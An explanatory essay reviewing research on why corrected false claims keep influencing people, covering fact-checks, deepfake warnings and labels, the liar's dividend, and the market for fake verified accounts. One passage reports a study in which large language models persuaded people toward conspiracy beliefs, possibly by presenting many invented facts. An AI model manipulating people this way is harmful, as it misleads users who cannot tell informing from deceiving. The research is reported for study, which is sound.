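Psychologists call the lasting influence of a claim people know is false the continued influence effect. The name comes from a 1994 paper by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert about an imaginary warehouse fire. American students read short messages about the investigation. In one, the police relayed reports that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet where a short circuit may have started the fire. Later, an investigator explained that the closet had been empty. A comparison group learned from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the students who had first read about the paint and gas referred to them much more when explaining the fire.

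Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, put the difference at 1.52 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and psychologists call a difference in these units d. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers and confirmed the result.

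An earlier attempt, by Connor Desai and Reimers in 2019, found no difference between the groups. This could mean the correction worked, but the comparison group had read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas was empty, so the denial itself may have given people the idea. Anyone who publicly denies an accusation that most people haven't heard runs the same risk.

### Why a retracted claim keeps working

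*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), a study of 61 students, found that the corrected claim kept its influence because it explained the fire, and not just because students remembered the paint and gas. Some students read a version of the story in which the paint and gas were in a shop across the street. When asked, 80 percent of them remembered what the shop sold, but they averaged only 1.13 inferences involving paint or gas. Students who read about the closet and then the correction averaged 3.40, almost as many as the 3.88 made by students who never saw a correction.

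In a second experiment, with 81 students, some received another explanation. After learning that the closet was empty, they read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. The table shows the average number of responses per student.

| What students read | Inferences blaming the paint and gas | Direct mentions of the paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
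| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The denial alone barely reduced students' inferences about the paint and gas. Students who were also given another cause made almost as few of these inferences as students who had never heard of the paint and gas. But those given another cause still mentioned the paint and gas often.

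These results fit the theory that people build a mental model of an event, a connected account of what happened and why. A denial removes the cause from this account and leaves a gap that people find uncomfortable, so they may prefer a complete account that is wrong to a correct one with a piece missing.

A rival theory attributes the failure to memory. People store both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while the correction takes effort to recall. Repeating the claim makes this worse, because familiar claims come to mind more easily. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* cites mounting evidence that corrections help most when people recognise that the claim was corrected earlier, which suggests that memory matters.

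*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports an experiment designed to distinguish between the two theories. The 435 participants read an accusation that a drug company had killed fish by dumping toxic waste in a river, and later a statement that there was no evidence against the company. Each statement came from either a journalist with a good record or a blogger with a bad one. Half the participants learned about each speaker's record just before reading the statement. The others learned about it later, after answering questions about what they thought had happened. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on other tasks before judging the company.

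The speakers' records affected only the half of participants who had known them in advance. For those people, a credible accuser increased later agreement with the accusation (a standardised effect of 0.35) and a credible corrector reduced it by about as much (−0.32). For the other half, both effects were close to zero. If recall were the only problem, the records should have affected both halves, because everyone had learned them well before the final questions.

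This is good evidence that people judge a source while they are building their account of an event and seldom revise it later. It doesn't rule out a role for memory, since Hey and colleagues accept that the second half might have forgotten the speakers' records, though they think this unlikely. They also found that people's first account of the event continued to influence their judgments alongside the revised one. Because every participant read the accusation, the experiment explains why some people relied on it more than others but doesn't measure how much harm remained after the correction.

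People can also hold on to conclusions they drew from a claim after it is corrected. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) gave 263 Americans a news article about an invented fraud and gave half of them a correction. The correction weakened readers' belief in the fraud more than their conclusions about the person's character. A second study, with 429 Dutch adults, found the same for several kinds of correction. Someone who reads that a man committed fraud may decide that he is dishonest, and the correction addresses only the fraud.

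The two 2026 studies are consistent with each other, because a mental model includes the inferences and feelings that people add to the facts. Neither study tested repetition, which may matter more when hundreds of accounts copy an accusation than when someone reads it once in a laboratory.

Hey and colleagues found that people who didn't yet know an accuser's record believed his accusation about as much as people who knew he was a reliable journalist. Learning later that he was unreliable made no measurable difference, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop an accusation by exposing the accuser. A reputation system would therefore help most by showing a source's record next to each claim, before people have taken in the claim.

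### What remains of an accusation after the person is cleared

Accusations against people might be easier to correct than false explanations of an event such as a fire, because readers need a cause to make sense of a fire but can form an impression of a person without any particular fact. Several studies have found that they are easier to correct, though accusations against politicians seem to be harder. In three experiments, Thorson (2016, *Belief Echoes*) found that negative information about politicians continued to shape attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson called these effects belief echoes.

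*Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people read that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. Those who read the claim and then its correction rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the claim, but only if the candidate belonged to the party they opposed. The claim may have kept affecting their ratings because it fitted what they already thought of that party's politicians.

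Thorson's dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes*, distinguishes two routes to this result. In the first, which is emotional and largely unconscious, bad news makes a stronger impression than its correction. In the second, a voter accepts that the claim is false but consciously infers that a candidate who attracts such claims has probably done something else wrong. The second route especially helps a liar who makes several unrelated accusations, since each one seems to support the rest.

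Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. Participants read short biographies of fictional candidates, then two mock social media posts about each. Some candidates were accused of misconduct and cleared by the second post, some were accused and never cleared, and some were not accused. Every participant saw all three conditions, and the researchers rotated the candidates among the conditions so that a candidate who was likeable for other reasons couldn't distort the result. The analysis covered 437 people in the first experiment and 517 in the second, 402 of whom came back two days later.

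The table shows how much worse cleared candidates did than candidates nobody had accused. Here, d is the average gap divided by how much the gap varied among participants.

| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, immediately | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Rating, after about half an hour | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Choice between two candidates, after about half an hour | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Rating, after two days | not measured | 0.27 |
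| Choice between two candidates, after two days | not measured | 0.22 |

If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 70 percent of people would have rated the cleared candidates lower immediately and about 61 percent later. With no lasting effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The refutations still undid much of the damage. Compared with the ratings people gave before reading any posts, an unrefuted accusation lowered a candidate's rating by a d of about 1.3, and a refuted one by less than 0.4.

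Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the remaining effect. Participants remembered accusations better than refutations, but the ratings gap persisted when Cohen and colleagues looked only at cases where people correctly recognised every post they had seen. Too few people remained after the same check to be sure about the choices. The immediate effect was larger among people who were younger, knew less about digital media or said they relied on intuition, but it did not differ by political orientation.

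Mickelberg and colleagues got a less consistent result with a man called John who had no connection with politics. In each of three experiments, about 300 Americans read 27 statements about John's behaviour, nearly all of them dull. In one version, the statements included a serious accusation that was later retracted. The table shows how much each accusation changed John's likability compared with a version without an accusation.

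| Accusation | Never retracted | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' beloved tree | −0.69 | +0.08 |

Only the dog accusation had a statistically significant effect after its retraction, although about a fifth of the damage remained in both of the first two experiments. The dog accusation initially did twice as much harm, so the remaining fifth was easier to detect. The combined estimate for all three experiments was −0.13, with a plausible range from −0.35 to 0.09, which is compatible with no lasting harm or a modest amount. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest the true effect may be too small for studies of this size to detect reliably.

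Cohen and colleagues could detect smaller effects because each participant judged many candidates and served as their own comparison. They also asked about politicians, whom many people already suspect of misconduct. Together, the experiments suggest that a clear and prompt correction removes most of the harm to a stranger's reputation, but that the remaining harm is large enough to matter in a close election.

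The candidates in Cohen and colleagues' experiment were fictional, so participants had no record to weigh against the accusation. Participants also rated each candidate immediately after reading the posts, so two days later some may have been repeating an opinion they remembered. James Talarico was much better known by October 2026, which probably protected him somewhat, but people who already disliked his party may have found the accusation easier to keep believing.

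### Fact-checks in the 2020 election

The evidence that corrections change beliefs is strong. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (2023), Coppock, Gross and colleagues ran eight experiments with 17,681 people during the last two months of the 2020 US presidential campaign. They used 21 false claims that were then circulating widely and fact-checks from PolitiFact, a non-partisan organisation. For each claim, they randomly assigned participants to see nothing, the claim alone, or the claim followed by the fact-check. Participants then rated the claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

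Seeing a claim raised belief in it by an average of 4.3 points, and the fact-check then lowered it by 10.5. People who saw both were about 6 points less convinced than people who saw neither, presumably because some had come across the claim before the experiment. At least a week later, 66 percent of this effect remained. In the two experiments that contacted people a third time, after more than two weeks, about half remained.

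The claims and the fact-checks each changed attitudes by less than a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the people and groups involved. This differs from a belief echo, in which some harm remains after a correction, because the false claims had done almost no harm to begin with. Most voters had firm opinions of the leading national politicians by the autumn of 2020, whereas Cohen and colleagues' participants knew their candidates from a short biography and two posts. A false accusation is likely to do the most lasting damage to someone the audience is only starting to learn about, such as a first-time candidate or a private citizen.

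Later work suggests that the effects of fact-checks are shorter-lived. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, followed 6,983 people in two experiments and found that the effects largely faded within two weeks. Among the earlier studies that Coppock and colleagues review, two found about 40 percent of the effect left after two weeks, and one on Covid-19 found none. Fact-checks probably vary in how long they last, and a single one shouldn't be expected to protect people for a whole campaign.

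Chae and colleagues also found no durable belief echoes. This is consistent with the study of fictional candidates, which ended after two days, because an echo could last for days but not weeks. A short echo is enough for somebody who releases an accusation just before people vote, as the makers of the Talarico video did.

Fading is also less harmful than it sounds, because as the fact-checks in the 2020 experiments wore off, people moved back towards the beliefs of those who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. The danger is that they see the claim again after the correction has faded. Chae and colleagues found that simple reminders to think about accuracy made corrections last significantly longer. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts* describes research in which fact-checks weakened after five to seven days, but people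 who received such reminders were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks.

### Why corrections rarely backfire

For some years, fact-checkers worried about the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some American conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. One explanation was that people defend beliefs tied to their political identity. Another was that a correction has to repeat the false claim, which makes the claim more familiar.

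Researchers then tested many more claims and seldom found the effect. Coppock and colleagues cite work by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood on 63 issues, in which corrections improved accuracy on more than 96 percent and backfired on none. In Coppock and colleagues' own experiments, the fact-check significantly reduced false belief in 20 of 24 tests and increased it in none. Both parties' supporters became more accurate, although Republicans moved less than Democrats when a fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their own side. Nyhan's later research also found that a fact-check of Donald Trump made his supporters more accurate without changing what they thought of him. Evidently, many people accept a correction because they can do so and still support their candidate.

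A correction can also hurt the outlet that publishes it. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) describes a survey of 2,862 people, led by Nyhan, which found that people who saw a news outlet correct its own mistake were better informed but trusted the outlet's reporting less. In the terms of the first section, an editor who admits an error loses L for certain, while one who keeps quiet loses it only if someone else finds the mistake, an expected loss of p × L. Unless readers punish concealment much more harshly than error, concern for reputation can discourage editors from admitting mistakes, even though doing so should improve their reputation.

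Corrections also affect false praise and false accusations differently. Dian van Huijstee's dissertation, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don’t Always Matter* (2026), includes experiments on claims related to Covid-19. Negative claims still influenced people's opinions after a correction, while corrected positive claims left people with a lower opinion than they had before seeing the claim. If the same holds in politics, a campaign that spreads invented praise of its own candidate risks lowering people's opinion of that candidate once the praise is corrected, while one that spreads an invented accusation may keep part of the gain even after the accusation is disproved.

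### Reach, fading and feelings

A correction can fail because people who saw the claim never see the correction, because its effect fades, or because it changes what they believe but not how they feel about the accused. Most experiments can't measure how many people a correction would reach, because the researchers show it to every participant who is meant to read it.

Let s be the share of the claim's audience that sees the correction, e the share of the harm that it removes among them, and k the share of that repair that lasts. The share of the total harm that the correction undoes is then

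s × e × k

Suppose a correction reaches 20 percent of the audience, removes 80 percent of the harm among them and keeps half of its effect. The 20 percent is invented, but the other two figures are roughly in line with the experiments on John and on the 2020 election. The correction undoes 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 8 percent, of the harm. Perfect wording would raise this only to 10 percent, while doubling the correction's reach would raise it to 16 percent. The calculation ignores any fading of the harm itself, but it shows why a correction that works well in a laboratory may achieve little outside one.

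The real value of s is hard to find. PolitiFact gave Coppock and colleagues its traffic figures for the fact-checks they used. Over eight weeks, fact-checks of claims that suited Republicans averaged 138,971 page views, and those of claims that suited Democrats averaged 45,123. These were among the site's more popular articles, so a typical fact-check gets fewer readers. The higher figure is about a sixth of the views reported for the Talarico post's first day, though some of those may have come from bots. Page views also don't show how many of a fact-check's readers had seen the claim. Corrections that users write on X appear beside the post, which helps them reach the people who see it, but they often arrive late.

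Repeating a correction or sending reminders can slow the fading of its effect. Changing people's feelings takes more explanation. Van Huijstee's dissertation found that strong, explanatory corrections worked better than simple ones, and that corrections after the claim worked better than warnings before it. Even the explanatory corrections reduced belief more than negative attitudes. She says in VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation leaves lasting impression even after correction* (2026) that a fact-check often corrects the facts but leaves the "broader erroneous conclusions" in place.

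In Talarico's case, a bare denial would have left people wondering why a former pupil would make such a serious accusation. A fuller correction could explain that the accuser was a fake, probably made by a Russian operation that had told almost the same story about another candidate in 2024. Like the petrol-soaked rags in the warehouse, this gives people another explanation for what they saw, and it addresses the suspicion that the accusation must have some basis. Nobody appears to have tested this correction on voters.

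### Whether AI makes correction cheaper

A chatbot can give each person this kind of explanation and answer their objections. *Just the Facts* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories (d = 0.79 and 1.15), unusually large effects for a correction. Its analysis of the conversations linked bigger changes of mind to factual argument rather than to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. The model seems to succeed mainly because it can find relevant evidence against the version of the theory each person believes, which a standard fact-check can't do.

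Sustained instruction can also change beliefs that short fact-checks had failed to change. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the four days before the 2024 election. Half took about 24 short lessons on how American elections work and on both parties' claims of fraud, with an AI tutor to explain the material. The others studied the branches of government in the same format. The election lessons raised confidence in US elections by 9.6 points out of 100 overall and by 14.7 points among people who were initially distrustful. The effect persisted two weeks later.

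Both groups had the AI tutor, so the experiment shows the value of the lessons but can't show whether the AI added anything. The researchers also rewarded participants for learning the material, and few people would work through two dozen lessons on election fraud in their own time.

Running a chatbot is cheap, but finding people willing to talk to it costs far more, as it did with Chen and colleagues' political chatbots. Somebody correcting a false accusation also has to find the particular people who saw it. A shocking video attracts viewers by itself, but a conversation about why it is false appeals mostly to people who already have doubts.

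The same technique also works for deception. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is about persuasion in the opposite direction, toward belief in conspiracies. It raises the possibility that models persuade by presenting many apparent facts, in which case they could be about equally persuasive whether the facts are true or invented. Someone unfamiliar with the subject would have trouble telling whether a model was informing or misleading them.

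Accusations about current events are harder for a chatbot to correct than old conspiracy theories, about which people have been publishing evidence for decades. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) applied the method to theories about events that were still developing, which is closer to Talarico's situation. But a model can only explain evidence that someone has already gathered. An AI system could have passed on the real former pupil's denial to thousands of people for a few cents each, but only after a fact-checker had found and phoned him.

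## Experiments on deepfakes that carry a warning

A warning can reach people before an accusation shapes their view of someone. Lawmakers who require labels on AI-made media rely on viewers to dismiss a deepfake once they know it is fake.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether viewers dismiss a deepfake video that carries a warning. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, and preregistered each one by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

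### Two fake confessions

The first two experiments, with American participants, used a 60-second video of a fictional local official named John Carter. It appeared to be hidden-camera footage of him in a bar, admitting he had taken a bribe. An actor performed the scene for a real version, and face-swapping software produced the deepfake. In a control version, noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. This showed what people thought of Carter without the confession, a baseline that earlier studies of deepfake warnings had lacked.

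Before watching the video, participants saw no warning, a generic warning ("Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos") or a specific one ("this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video"). Afterwards they answered whether Carter was guilty of a crime on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint was "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

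The first experiment compared only the control video with the specifically labelled deepfake. Average guilt was −0.40 after the control and 0.87 after the deepfake, which also made Carter seem less suitable for public office. The second experiment tested every combination of video and warning.

| Video | Warning | Average guilt | Called Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |
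| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real | Generic | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real | Specific | 1.29 | 65.8% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised guilt from −0.29 to 2.14, or by 2.43 points. With the specific warning, guilt was 0.62, which is 1.52 points lower. The warning therefore removed about 63 percent of the effect and left about 37 percent. These shares are rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. The test statistics imply that the remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to two-thirds of the original.

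The generic warning removed 58 percent, almost as much, but it didn't make people any more likely to think the video was a deepfake. It seems to have made them generally doubtful instead of helping them recognise a fake.

The third experiment, with British participants, used a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, who confessed to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. This time AI generated the whole deepfake, after training on a three-minute video of the actor. The specific warning reduced the share of people who believed the confession because of the video from 87.5 to 56 percent. The experiment had no control video, so we don't know how much of the deepfake's effect remained after the warning.

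### People who believed the warning

Some participants kept relying on the confession even though they agreed that the deepfake was fake, while others may have done so because they didn't trust the label. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the labelled deepfake agreed that it was fake. Their average guilt rating was also 0.87, and more than half of them still cited the confession as a reason for calling Carter guilty. In the second experiment, the 47 people who had seen either warning and thought the deepfake was fake gave an average guilt rating of 0.43, still above the control group's −0.29.

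Viewers who recognised the fake mentioned flaws in the video more often than the warning. As AI video improves and such flaws disappear, viewers will have to rely more on the warning to recognise fakes.

The main doubt about these results comes from the fictional setting. Carter doesn't exist, so participants were judging an invented official by a video that was fake within the story. People who watch a crime film call a character guilty even though they know the film is fiction, and some participants may have treated the confession the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested confusion about the story.

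The attention check may also have exaggerated the remaining effect. The researchers excluded people who couldn't recall where Carter said the money was hidden, and some of them may have stopped listening because of the warning.

A study of real politicians suggests that the fictional setting isn't the whole explanation. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a week-long experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. In the American deepfake, Representative Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the videos were fake.

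### A fake witness with a bad reputation

Warnings might work better if viewers also had reason to distrust the person in the video. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman said she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. A control group saw no clip.

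Some participants first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false. In both experiments the warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt but left them well above the control group's. The accusation may have kept some of its influence partly because participants had no other suspect to blame, as in the warehouse-fire experiments.

The first experiment tried to make the witness less credible by changing her accent, because earlier research had found that listeners often trust foreign accents less. Instead, participants believed the witness more when AI gave her an Indian accent than when it gave her a British one, and they were less likely to think the video was fake. British listeners may notice flaws in an artificial voice more easily when it has a familiar accent.

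In the second experiment, a voiceover before the clip introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The bad record lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but the warning made less difference when the witness had a bad record. The bad record and the warning together removed only about half of the effect that the deepfake had when the witness was respected and there was no warning.

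The test statistics also allow a rough estimate of what each would have done alone.

| Measure | Share of the deepfake's effect removed |
|---|---|
| Warning alone | about 30% |
| Bad record alone | just under 40% |
| Both | about 50% |

If the two effects had added up, they would have removed almost 70 percent. The overlap makes sense because someone who already doubts a witness has less belief left for a warning to remove.

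This result is evidence against the hope that a bad reputation neutralises a claim. About 60 percent of the accusation's effect survived the bad record alone, even though the conditions favoured discounting the accusation. Participants heard about the witness's record immediately before she made it, and fraud convictions are about as relevant to honesty as a record can be. In the first section's terms, a speaker who is exposed can lose L and still keep much of the gain g.

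A deepfake also puts at risk the reputation of someone who never made the claim. The woman in the clip had accused nobody, so her background should not have mattered to viewers who accepted the warning. But the test statistics imply that even among people who saw the warning, the accusation did more damage when she was introduced as a doctor.

Spearing and colleagues caution that such attacks can unfairly harm the people shown in deepfakes. In the Talarico case, an attack on the accuser's character could have hurt the real former pupil. Discrediting the maker of the video would be fairer, but the experiments didn't test that.

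### What labels do to true and unlabelled posts

Warnings can also make people doubt genuine evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, falsely labelling the real confession as a deepfake cut guilt from 2.18 to 1.29, which removed about 36 percent of the real video's effect. The effect of warnings didn't clearly differ between the real and fake videos. In the third experiment, the false label made a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings and want platforms to be certain that a video is fake before labelling it. They also suggest considering whether to remove deepfakes, because a label leaves some of the harm in place.

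Labels on AI-made images describe how the picture was made, but readers may take them as a verdict on the accompanying claim. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found that labels lowered belief in the claims that AI images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments, and reduced people's willingness to share the posts by less. All the images were misleading, so the study couldn't show how labels affect responses to true claims.

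In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people, showing them true and false claims paired with AI-made or human-made images. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in the false claims that came with them, as intended. But the labels also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. A liar could therefore benefit from the labels on other people's images by putting a false caption on an old photograph.

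A larger pair of survey experiments, with 11,044 people, produced similar results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labels lowered belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. When only some of the AI images carried labels, people were also more likely to think the unlabelled content was authentic.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured the size of this side effect. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 imitation posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. For two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief that the pictured event had happened was about 0.09 lower when the image was labelled. Seeing labels on some posts raised belief in unlabelled ones by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading"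 worked equally well, so people may treat any label as a general signal to be careful.

The side effect matters most when a platform misses most of the fakes. Let q be the share of AI-made fakes that it labels. The average change in belief in those fakes is

−0.09q + 0.019(1 − q)

This is negative only if q is above about 0.17, so on these figures a platform that labels less than about 17 percent of the fakes would make people believe them more on average. The true threshold may be lower. Belief rose by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which could be due to chance, and by 0.024 for real photographs, for which greater trust is a benefit. Using 0.011 reduces the threshold to 11 percent. The calculation also assumes that the side effect stays the same size when labels are rarer than they were in the experiment.

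All of these results come from surveys. The imitation Instagram posts were the closest to a real feed, but they had no like counts, and participants had to judge every image. The confession and hit-and-run experiments were less like ordinary use, because each participant saw a single video after a prominent warning. People scrolling through a feed may not notice a small label.

Evidence from a live platform is less encouraging. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of Twitter, now X, which found that misinformation warnings had no overall effect on how much people interacted with posts, although well-explained warnings could reduce interaction.

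Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) measured demand for a news outlet's newsletter as well as opinions. They gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image, which sometimes carried a label. Average demand changed little. But many people thought that even the real photograph was synthetic, and among them both demand and the outlet's perceived quality were about 10 percentage points lower. Labels did little to correct this mistake. The belief may not have caused the whole difference, because some of these people may already have distrusted the outlet and so been quicker to suspect its pictures.

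### False claims that a real scandal is fake

A politician caught in a real scandal can try to exploit the same doubts. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched embarrassing remarks that one of four former politicians had really made. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

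Against written reports, the two versions of the lie raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. The lie raised support even among people who favored the other party.

Claiming that a real video was fake mostly failed to help politicians. Only one of four tests found a benefit, a rise of 0.14 standard deviations when the politician blamed opponents. By the time of that test, in November 2022, only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in early 2021. The test also came just after an election, when people may have been more partisan. All five experiments predate today's AI video, so viewers may now find it easier to believe that a real recording is fake.

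The deepfake excuse may not be much better than older ones. Claiming misinformation gave politicians 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but its advantage over a plain denial could be due to chance. Claiming misinformation also didn't reduce general trust in the media compared with staying silent. In one experiment, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain, which was only 0.08 standard deviations.

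Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a stronger result with video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants had to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the clip a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

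People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think that the real clip was manipulated, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the politicians' advantage. Much of the rest may be because an apology does damage by confirming the scandal. Nobody saw a politician stay silent, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of apologizing.

The source of a false claim may matter too. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, politicians usually gained nothing by calling a real video fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a false warning that seemed to come from a social media platform reduced the effect of a real confession by about a third. The studies measured different things, but they suggest that a guilty politician would gain more from persuading a platform to mislabel a real video than from disputing it without the platform's help.

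## The market for fake accounts and proposals to verify that users are people

Warnings and corrections come after someone has made a claim, while fear for a reputation can stop a speaker from making it. That fear won't stop speakers who can easily take a new name, which on many large sites requires only an email address and a text message.

### Why honest newcomers pay for dishonest ones

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community where anyone can take a new name for free. People meet in random pairs, and each can look up what the other has done under their current name. Each then chooses to deal honestly or cheat. The table shows what one player earns from a meeting.

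| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player is honest | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

Over ten rounds in a community that trusts newcomers, a person earns 10 by dealing honestly, or 20 by cheating every time and taking a new name after each round. The trust therefore won't last.

Now suppose that established members cheat every newcomer once. A member who cheats another member and then changes names gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in the next, because a newcomer gets −1 instead of 1. Cheating is no longer worthwhile for anyone who is likely to stay. But an honest newcomer also loses 2, and the established member gains only 1 from that loss, so the community as a whole is worse off.

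Friedman and Resnick call this treatment paying dues. They proved that in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement produces much more cooperation. If members instead trusted everybody until the first time anyone cheated, a single troublemaker or accidental mistake would end all trust.

They also give the real example of a girl who for months deceived an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterwards, members agreed to give a coordinator information showing that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

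### One person posing as many

When names are free, one person can also use many at once. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots submitted nearly 18 million of the public comments that the US Federal Communications Commission requested in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules.

Computer scientists call one party's use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a system can't rule out such attacks without a trusted authority to certify identities, except under conditions that no large network is likely to meet.

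If a website requires a puzzle for each new account, and the puzzle takes a cheap phone one minute to solve, an attacker with 500 times the phone's computing power can open 500 accounts in that minute. The attacker can then reuse the same machines and have 30,000 accounts after an hour, unless the site tests all its accounts at the same moment.

Asking members to vouch for each other doesn't keep out fake accounts. If a newcomer needs three vouchers, an attacker who controls three accounts can admit a fourth, and then as many more as he likes. These accounts can also rate one another favourably, so a reputation system that counts favourable ratings is open to the same attack.

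Douceur noted that many systems implicitly depend on an authority, for instance when they identify a computer by its internet address. A site that asks for a phone number also depends on the mobile networks, so its check is only as strong as their control over who gets a number.

### The price of a verified account

Most platforms verify a new account by texting a code to a phone number. This check is weak because vendors with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers will receive the code for a customer and pass it on. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), the first systematic study of this trade, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks daily prices in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms.

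The researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the ten largest. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* explains that a script collects each vendor's price and stock for each country and platform combination. The average gives more weight to offers with more stock, so a few very expensive items can't distort it. The index draws on only four or five vendors at a time and records asking prices, not completed sales.

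The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 as $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. It attributes the high Japanese and Australian prices to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Prices also varied by platform.

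| Platform | Average price of one verification, worldwide |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Facebook, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

As The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) points out, verification is cheaper on platforms that don't show users' phone numbers. On WhatsApp and Telegram, the number reveals an account's country, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can discuss American politics without most readers noticing where it comes from.

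This difference also showed up before elections. The researchers examined prices for eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of an account rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They think influence operations caused the extra demand. The pattern fits that explanation well, although they could see only the prices, not the buyers.

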